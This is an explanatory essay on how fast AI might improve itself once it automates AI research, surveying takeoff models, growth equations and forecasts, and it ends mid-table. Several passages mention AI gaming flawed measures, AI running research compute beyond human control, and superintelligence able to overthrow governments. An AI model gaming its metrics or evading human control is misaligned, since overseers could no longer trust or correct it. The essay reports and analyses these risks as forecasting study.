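# Months or Years: How Fast AI Would Improve Itself Once It Does AI Research

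## What is being timed, and the basic model of AI improving AI

Recursive self-improvement is when artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build still better ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord uses the term broadly. It covers AI that assists people who still do almost all of the work as well as AI that does everything, whether the feedback loop runs away or soon dies out. Weaker forms are already under way, with AI systems writing code for their successors and running some of the experiments that improve them.

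Researchers disagree about how fast progress would become as AI takes over more of this work. Some expect the loop to compress years of AI progress into months. Others expect progress to speed up over several years, though many of them see a real chance that it would take only months. Sceptics doubt that the loop can sustain itself. Much of this disagreement is about the facts of AI research, but some of it arises only because forecasters use different start and end points, and it disappears once they state what they are timing.

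### From software to chips to factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI can advance its own development. In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, better data and better ways to use existing models. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML to make each chip better. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining the raw materials and building the factories.

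The loops differ most in their delays. Training a new leading AI system takes about three months, and smaller changes to a finished model take much less. A better chip design helps only after factories have made a large stock of the new chips, which takes many months. Building a new chip factory takes years. Davidson and his co-authors also expect AI to take over the work in that order. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies own the data and workflows needed to automate it. Chip research involves physical experiments and depends on specialist knowledge that people outside those companies pass from master to apprentice. Automating chip production would require advanced robots.

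From these loops they derive three kinds of intelligence explosion, their term for a period when feedback makes AI progress very fast (they set no threshold for "very fast"). A software intelligence explosion needs only better software, with the stock of chips held fixed. An AI-technology intelligence explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack one needs AI-built factories too.

The dispute over months or years is mostly about the cognitive phase, when AI progress speeds up through software and research labour alone, before AI-built factories, chips and robots add to it. Chip design is also cognitive work, but new chips must be manufactured before AI can run on them, so it belongs to the later phases. In practice, the stock of chips would keep growing during the cognitive phase through ordinary investment. Modellers hold it fixed to isolate the effect of software, which makes their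 results conservative in that respect.

An explosion could still follow a slow cognitive phase. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop alone sustains accelerating progress at about 50%. Adding chip technology raises their estimate to 75%, and adding chip production as well raises it to 90%. All three estimates leave aside regulation and other human obstacles. They are judgements based on rather thin data, but the ordering seems sound, since each added loop can only help. The added loops have long delays, however, so an explosion that depended on them would take longer.

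### Start, end and amount

Takeoff is the transition from AI that assists AI research to AI that far surpasses human researchers. Neither end point is precisely defined, so the same forecast can imply a takeoff of years or months, depending on the end points chosen.

In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. The essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports a central estimate of about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Because this period is defined by tasks across the whole economy, much of the acceleration would happen before it begins if AI research is automated ahead of other work.

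*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) measures a different quantity because it starts the clock later, when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Even "full automation" has to be defined numerically, since replacing each researcher with one slightly better system barely adds to the research labour available, while replacing each with a million far better ones multiplies it enormously. Davidson and Houlden use 30 equally capable copies per researcher, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which makes 900 times as much thinking. They note that the explosion would start slowly and build over perhaps several years under a much weaker definition, and that a big part of it would be over before the clock started under a much stronger one.

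The end point is harder still, because "far beyond human researchers" has no agreed measure. A common way round this is to fix an amount of progress instead, counted in years at the earlier pace, and to ask how quickly it arrives. Davidson and Houlden simulate the period after full automation and give these probabilities:

| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
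|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

All four numbers come from one model with one starting point. Someone who says "months" and means three years' worth of progress could agree with someone who says "years" and means ten years' worth, since both claims fit this table. A year's worth here counts all AI progress at the recent pace, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to growing computing power (compute). If compute stays fixed, software has to supply all the progress, so making three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

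### Speed, continuity and date

A rise in AI ability can be continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, and still be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski even though each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away. The case for a software intelligence explosion in Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, requires only ordinary improvements that feed back on one another, with no sudden jump.

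How fast AI improves itself is also a separate question from when it starts. Someone could consistently expect AI to take over AI research very soon but then need ten years to get far beyond people, or expect the handover in 2045 and the rest within a few months. The two are related, though. Eth and Davidson argue that an early handover makes acceleration more likely, because researchers will have used up fewer of the easy improvements. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists fourteen common mistakes, including using the same words to forecast very different things.

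The early literature did not separate these questions. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), implies no particular duration. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave one in a short 1996 piece, quoted in Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to four years. This version depends on faster hardware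 and assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. Hutter adds that such a "speed explosion" need not be an explosion of intelligence.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson then debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki entry "The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange as a book of the same title in 2013. Yudkowsky held that AI would rise rapidly ("foom"). Hanson held that it would rise gradually, though he did not mean slowly. By Hanson's estimates, which Hutter cites, the economy once doubled every 250,000 years, then every 900 years after the spread of farming, and now doubles every 15 years. Another change of that kind could bring doublings every month or even every week. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013),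 Yudkowsky recast the problem as one about returns on reinvested thinking, or how much more thinking ability a given amount of thinking produces, which is still the question behind the models in use today.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up Hanson's side of the argument. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines takeoff as slow if the world economy completes a doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The argument for a slow takeoff is that a worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and would have almost as large an effect, so it should come first and raise economic output. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 5% for doubling in fifteen. A slow takeoff also means that AI transforms the world earlier,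 because weaker systems are already doing so before the strongest ones arrive.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out a weakness in the test, which is that AI can improve steadily for years and barely affect world output until near the end. The discussion under that post includes arithmetic that shows how the growth rate of AI output determines the result. Suppose AI simply adds its output to that of people, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year as AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. It has already roughly doubled over the four years before that, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If AI output grows fivefold every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only a third as much as people do. The economy grew by only about a third in the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output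 grew at a steady rate. In the same discussion, the test's originator raised the probability of a fast takeoff on this definition from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of it on cases close to the boundary. World output is therefore a poor measure of the speed of the cognitive phase, most of which could take place inside a few companies.

### The basic model

Most quantitative work on the software loop starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. In the form used here, leaving out a constant for the units, it reads:

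dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. E is the amount of research labour at work.

The exponent λ (lambda) captures the loss from duplicated work, which economists call stepping on toes. People who do research in parallel repeat one another's efforts and have to coordinate, so λ is at most 1. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers get only about one and a half times as much done.

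The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed group of researchers would improve software by the same percentage every year. When β is above zero, that percentage falls as software gets better, because researchers make the easy improvements first. For example, if β is 0.5, once software is four times as good, the same group improves it at half the original percentage rate.

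Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = A^(−β) · E^λ

While people do the research, E depends on hiring. For software to keep improving at a steady percentage rate, E has to grow just fast enough to cancel the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A. Software then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. This ratio, called the returns to research, or r, is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore try to estimate r now from the record of human research, before research is fully automated.

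When AI does all the research, E no longer depends on hiring. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting A in the place of E, again without the constant, gives:

(dA/dt) / A = A^(λ−β)

As software improves, its growth rate rises if λ > β, falls if λ < β, and stays constant if the two are equal. The condition λ > β is equivalent to r = λ/β > 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

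Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. The number of papers needed for the next doubling varies. The values of r and the last column follow from the same arithmetic.

| Returns to research | Papers needed for the first three doublings | Months each one takes | Time for ten doublings |
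|---|---|---|---|
| r ≈ 0.6 | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | about 19 years |
| r = 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 20 months |
| r ≈ 1.7 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | about 7.5 months |

Research gets harder in every row. Progress accelerates in the bottom row because each time software becomes twice as good, the number of papers needed rises by half while the number of AI researchers doubles. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good, so modest-looking differences in r make the difference between months and decades. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a historical parallel. The human population took some 1,100 years to double from 200 million and only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, since more people also meant more ideas for growing food.

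The time a given improvement takes depends on both r and how fast software is improving when AI research becomes fully automated. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore doesn't determine whether it takes months or years. Take λ = 1 and suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as good within the first year. Eth and Davidson guess that this is similar to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware together. A thousandfold improvement takes about four and a half years. If r = 1.2 but the first doubling takes a year, each doubling is faster than the last, but the same thousandfold improvement takes more than six years.

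The pace also depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio, r. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling is 29% shorter than the last. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, r is still 2, but each doubling is only 13% shorter.

Taken literally, the equation predicts infinite improvement in finite time when r is above 1. In the bottom row of the table, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The usual interpretation is that the equation holds for a while, until some limit slows progress, perhaps after software has improved a great deal. Davidson and Houlden include such a limit by lowering r a little with every doubling until it reaches zero. Ord also shows that the infinity results from using a power of A in the equation. If dA/dt is instead proportional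 to A · log A, A grows faster than any exponential but does not become infinite in finite time. The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas real AI systems are developed in rounds of finite length.

A second simplification is that the step replacing E with A covers only efficiency, or how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and points out that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. He regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become smarter. Eth and Davidson include greater ability by counting an improvement as one doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as doubling the number of copies would. This leaves the equation unchanged, but the conversion rate is partly guesswork, so the published estimates of r, which fall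 on both sides of 1, are too.

Those estimates also do not all measure the same thing, because authors define r differently. Eth and Davidson define it as the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research, which is λ/β in the model above. Davidson and Houlden multiply this by a further factor, α (alpha), because research also needs computing power for experiments, and extra labour achieves less without extra experiments. Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the three versions of r are 2, 1 and 1.3. Eth and Davidson's 2 and Ord's 1.3 differ only in notation, since λ/β and 1 + λ − β pass 1 at the same point. Eth and Davidson's 2 and Davidson and Houlden's 1 reflect a real disagreement about whether the loop accelerates or the need for experiments holds it to a constant pace.

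## The case that it takes months

The case for months rests mainly on the claims that AI will add an enormous amount of research labour and that returns to research are high enough for that labour to keep speeding up progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give numbers for both in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of today's neural networks, as well as Davidson, Eth and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They say only that AI could compress years of progress into months or less, and describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Several forecasters went further in November 2026, after the evaluation group METR estimated that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

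### The size of the workforce

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10^13 tokens a day with the compute it has for running models. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing 10^13 by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a day's work could be off by a factor of ten either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ.

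At a company with 5,000 human researchers, 20 million AI researchers would be 4,000 per human. Davidson and Houlden start their simulation with the equivalent of 900 per human. The central estimate of 4,000 is well above that, and the low estimate of 400 is somewhat below it.

The estimate assumes that AI with expert-level skill will cost about as much to run as today's models. It also uses all of OpenAI's capacity, including the part now serving customers. With a tenth of that capacity, the company would have 2 million AI researchers on the central estimate and 200,000 at the low end, still far more than the number of human researchers it employs.

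The workforce would then grow as software became more efficient. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Some of that fall came from better hardware, but if software accounted for all of it, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in between eight months and two years, compared with the seven decades it took the number of researchers in the United States to grow that much.

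Chan and colleagues argue that numbers matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. That seems right, but it is better evidence about losing researchers than about gaining them. The first 5,000 people presumably work on the most promising ideas, and the next 20 million would have to share the remaining ideas and the same chips for experiments.

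A more basic objection is that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not substitute for one genius. Chan and colleagues accept this, but they think it could make the loop faster. In their model, doubling an AI's ability is equivalent to running two copies of it. If talent matters much more than numbers, doubling ability is worth more than that, and the model understates the acceleration. This reply depends on AI research continuing to make AI more able. If most of the gains only make existing AI cheaper to run, the company gets more mediocre researchers and the objection stands. The reply also doesn't imply that AI will reach the level of the best researchers any sooner.

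### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues put numbers into the basic model from the previous section. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

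For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. The following doublings take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2.0 months and so on, down to about two weeks for the ninth. A tenfold increase in pace requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine gives:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

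Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes late. In the first twelve months, software doubles about 3.7 times, compared with 2.7 times at the old pace. With the loop, all nine doublings take 17 months instead of about 40. The equation would reach infinity about seven weeks later, though Chan and colleagues accept that real constraints rule this out. Someone counting from full automation could fairly say the takeoff lasts well over a year, even though by the end years of progress take only months.

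The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it includes no initial speedup from the arrival of millions of AI researchers. Its first doubling happens after full automation but takes as long as doublings take now, while people still do much of the research. If the AI researchers cut the first doubling to one month, every later doubling would shorten in proportion, and all nine would take just under four months.

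The estimated λ of 1.40 is harder to accept, because λ is at most 1 in the basic model. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers get 2.6 times as much done. A likely reason for the high estimate, which Chan and colleagues mention, is that compute grew rapidly alongside the number of researchers in the years studied, so some of the progress due to compute may have been attributed to researchers. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, each doubling takes about 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months, which is only somewhat later. Whether r is above 1 matters far more, and for two of the three subfields the 90% uncertainty range extends well below 1.

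The calculation also leaves out the following:

- It ignores limits on compute for experiments and on data.
- It assumes that AI can do every research task, so that none is left to hold up the rest.
- It sets no minimum time for a round of improvement, so its ninth doubling takes two weeks, far less than a long training run.
- It assumes that doubling the efficiency of training is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues themselves call potentially questionable.
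- It extends an equation that economists have checked against growth of a few per cent a year to growth hundreds of times faster.

Some omitted factors would make takeoff faster. Most estimates of r ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools for the model. Researchers might also learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, which would let them learn more from the same compute. These factors don't obviously offset the list above, and Chan and colleagues do not say that they do.

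### AI 2027 and its successors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario forecast for AI, meaning a detailed, dated description of one possible future. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. In contributor Scott Alexander's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to boost AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence, or ability far beyond the best people, by early 2028.

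In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arrive within months of one another, because each does much of the work of building the next. The interval from human level to superintelligence is therefore a little over half a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

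In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), that runs from the automation of coding, through the automation of research taste (the ability to judge which experiments are worth running), to an intelligence explosion. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models did, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They had come to distrust the older method, which relied on the length of task AI can complete, because nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation.

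The milestones in these forecasts are as follows, with the group's latest estimates where it gave any:

| Milestone | What counts as reaching it | Estimate in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
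| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | |

The estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) imply a short interval between the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Each forecaster gives at least about a one-in-three chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. Less than fourteen months remained before 2028 at the time of the update, so both milestones would have to arrive within that time.

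Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher can use it to build better AI, so AI that is better than the top experts in every other field should come soon after. But this step could take longer than it sounds. Chan and colleagues note that an AI agent can quickly test a change to another AI, while progress in fields such as biology might have to wait for slower and costlier feedback from the real world.

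Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. These extrapolations are useful for estimating dates, but they do not model how automation would speed up later progress, so they cannot show how long a takeoff would last.

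The AI Futures Model does include that feedback. Using METR's findings, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, which puts it about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. When they keep only the model runs that match this figure, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

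That February date deserves less weight than its precision suggests. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a speed-up this large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance, so the result depends on a small set of unusual runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion. As a check, they include a much simpler model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in around a year, but only if software can sustain the acceleration by itself. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

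### From mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), reaches a similar view without a model of this kind. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps by 2027.

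In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel puts the progress in that single year at the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so this means about six years' progress in one. Davidson and Houlden's probabilities for three and ten years' worth of progress suggest that six years' worth in the first year after full automation would be a little less likely than not.

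The argument starts with how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. A year later they could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began to solve open research problems, and one system then solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Patel attributes this to persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, in a domain where AI can check whether an answer is right.

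Ord has objected that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees, but finds it alarming that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. They may also matter less in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is of little use to them without new concepts. AI companies want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain why. Patel thinks trying thousands of ideas and keeping the few that help would be a very good way to improve AI, even though it would be a poor way to do mathematics.

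Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that they could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already worked out important parts of it. A tireless system that had read everything might have put those parts together sooner. But this is easier to see in hindsight, because a researcher in 2015 had many other half-finished ideas to combine and no way of knowing which combination would matter.

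Checking results also takes more time and computing power in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can quickly check a fully written-out proof, but testing a training method requires training a model with it. Chan and colleagues add that small experiments may reveal little about what works for the largest models. AI could therefore be as good at AI research as it is at mathematics and still progress more slowly, because it would spend more time waiting for results.

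Patel has since answered several objections, including one from a reader who uses AI at work every day and wrote that nothing there looked like the change Patel describes. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and has often argued that models learn too poorly on the job to replace many workers. But the forecast only requires AI to become very good at one job, AI research, because better learning methods tend to help everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also works for general text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same methods now help in many other fields.

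Cindy Wu raises a harder problem, which is that AI can only optimise a measure somebody has defined, and a system that optimises a flawed measure learns to score well without becoming more capable. On this view, much of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into tests a model cannot game. Patel replies that good measures already exist. During pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen. They could also measure how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

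Wu also doubted that AI could simply automate the supply of good training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public pre-training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and generating artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in the subjects the data covers, so an AI that replaced them could do it too.

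That is a good answer for pre-training, but it covers only part of the problem Wu raised. Models learn particular kinds of work mostly in later training, where someone has to decide what a good legal brief or a good experiment looks like. Patel's tests would show whether a model had become more capable in general, but they wouldn't provide the thousands of reliable exercises it could learn each job from.

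### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano was the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), he gave a one in three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, AI companies will have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the argument the board member made in one of that year's Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety. He said that, judging by progress since 2018, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster. He sees no evidence that progress will slow in that time, and thinks it is reasonably likely to continue for another ten years.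 AI improving AI could then shorten the time further.

Like Patel, he treats mathematics as a warning. He says that in October 2026, AI produced a surge of mathematical advances that surpassed those of the previous decade. He thinks machine learning is similar enough to mathematics for the same to happen there. Machine learning is messier and more limited by compute, but companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), which introduces the lectures, forecasts much faster gains in AI's abilities within a year or two.

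His estimate is short partly because he thinks the end point is already close. If progress at the recent pace would get there in four years, getting there in one would take an average of four times that pace. This is a large acceleration, but much smaller than the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation. If the end point is twelve years away at the recent pace, the same forecast needs an average of twelve times that pace and depends far more on the argument from mathematics.

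Christiano's account of how AI develops has changed less than his predicted dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. As he expected, weaker but useful AI came before stronger AI. But he also expected the weaker AI to transform the economy before stronger AI arrived, and the world economy has not come close to doubling in the past four years. If superintelligence arrived within a year and world output doubled in the year after, the takeoff would probably count as fast by his 2018 test.

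Forecasts this short are still unusual. Ajeya Cotra of METR has said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in the AI safety community, most people expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. Christiano himself thinks the kind of superintelligence he fears is more likely than not to be over a year away.

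## The case for years, with a real chance of months

Many forecasters think takeoff will most likely be a continuous acceleration over several years, but they also see a substantial chance that it will take only months. The probability they give to months is called the fast tail. Christiano's forecast for the arrival of superintelligence is split in a similar way, with a longer wait more likely but a substantial chance of a shorter one.

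Forecasters' central estimate is years because AI research has many frictions that slow the self-improvement loop. They also give months a real chance because nobody has measured those frictions well, and the loop could finish in months if they are somewhat weaker than expected.

### Why the central estimate is in years

One reason is that AI automates research piece by piece, and each gain shifts the work to a new constraint. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI automates coding before research taste. Further gains in coding then matter less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

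Partial automation also gives only modest speed-ups. Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20% of its cognitive tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast at 40%, since people would still have to do the rest. But if the speed of research depended only on the human share of the work, 90% automation would make it ten times as fast. Automating tasks gradually therefore delays the acceleration, but it also means that much of it comes as the last tasks are automated.

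Progress can also be lost between one round of improvement and the next, as the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). For a runaway loop, AI must improve itself without outside help, each improvement must make the next one bigger, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert agrees that AI is already improving AI, but thinks friction undermines all three conditions.

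Much of the friction comes from how narrow automated research is. AI agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a fixed test. But lower error doesn't always make a model more useful to people, and the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together. Lambert thinks over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the later training that makes a raw model useful, lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. There was also great excitement about automating part of this research while Lambert was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, but the software meant to search for better model designs never changed how he worked.

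Large numbers of agents are also hard to use well. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had found OpenAI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, so his view that it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 agents at one problem now looks too strong. But in AI research, that many agents would also have to compete for chips to run their experiments.

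Finally, people decide who gets computing power. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle, but doubts that any company will let AI use billions of dollars' worth of research compute entirely on its own.

Lambert expects a few years of this lossy improvement, with progress closer to linear than exponential, and no fast takeoff. The frictions seem real, but a loop can lose a lot in every round and still accelerate. The basic model already allows for duplicated work, and software in it still accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. Whether friction rules out a takeoff of months depends on how large it is, which Interconnects does not estimate.

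### Davidson's estimate from 2023

Davidson's 2023 work for Open Philanthropy quantified a view of this kind. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the compute used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The length of takeoff is then the increase in effective compute it requires, divided by how fast effective compute grows.

Davidson's best guess was that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Covering that distance would take almost six years at fivefold annual growth and two years at a hundredfold.

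The distance could also be much shorter. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large takes roughly ten times the compute. If a tenfold increase were enough, takeoff would last about 17 months at the slower speed and six months at the faster one. But machines have often automated large parts of human work using methods that didn't help with the rest, so AI might manage 20% of tasks long before it could manage all of them.

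The table below gives Davidson's probabilities. In the middle column, full automation takes 10^31 computing operations with 2020 algorithms, but his median estimate was 10^36.

| Takeoff shorter than | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | The same, if full automation needs less compute | 20% to 100% of AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
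| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

The last column is slower because it is measured from an earlier starting point. Davidson also gave about a 10% chance that the takeoff in the first column would last less than three months, though he called that figure especially shaky.

Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year even if it were fully continuous, with no sudden jump in ability.

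These numbers are now mostly out of date. Davidson's model originally predicted full automation in about 2040. The AI Futures Project points out that compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and that with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If full automation comes that early, it probably takes less compute than Davidson's median estimate, so the faster middle column would be the better guide.

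### Four inputs and a simulation

In August 2025 Davidson and Houlden took up the question again, starting the clock at full automation. Their simulation has four inputs:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
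| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

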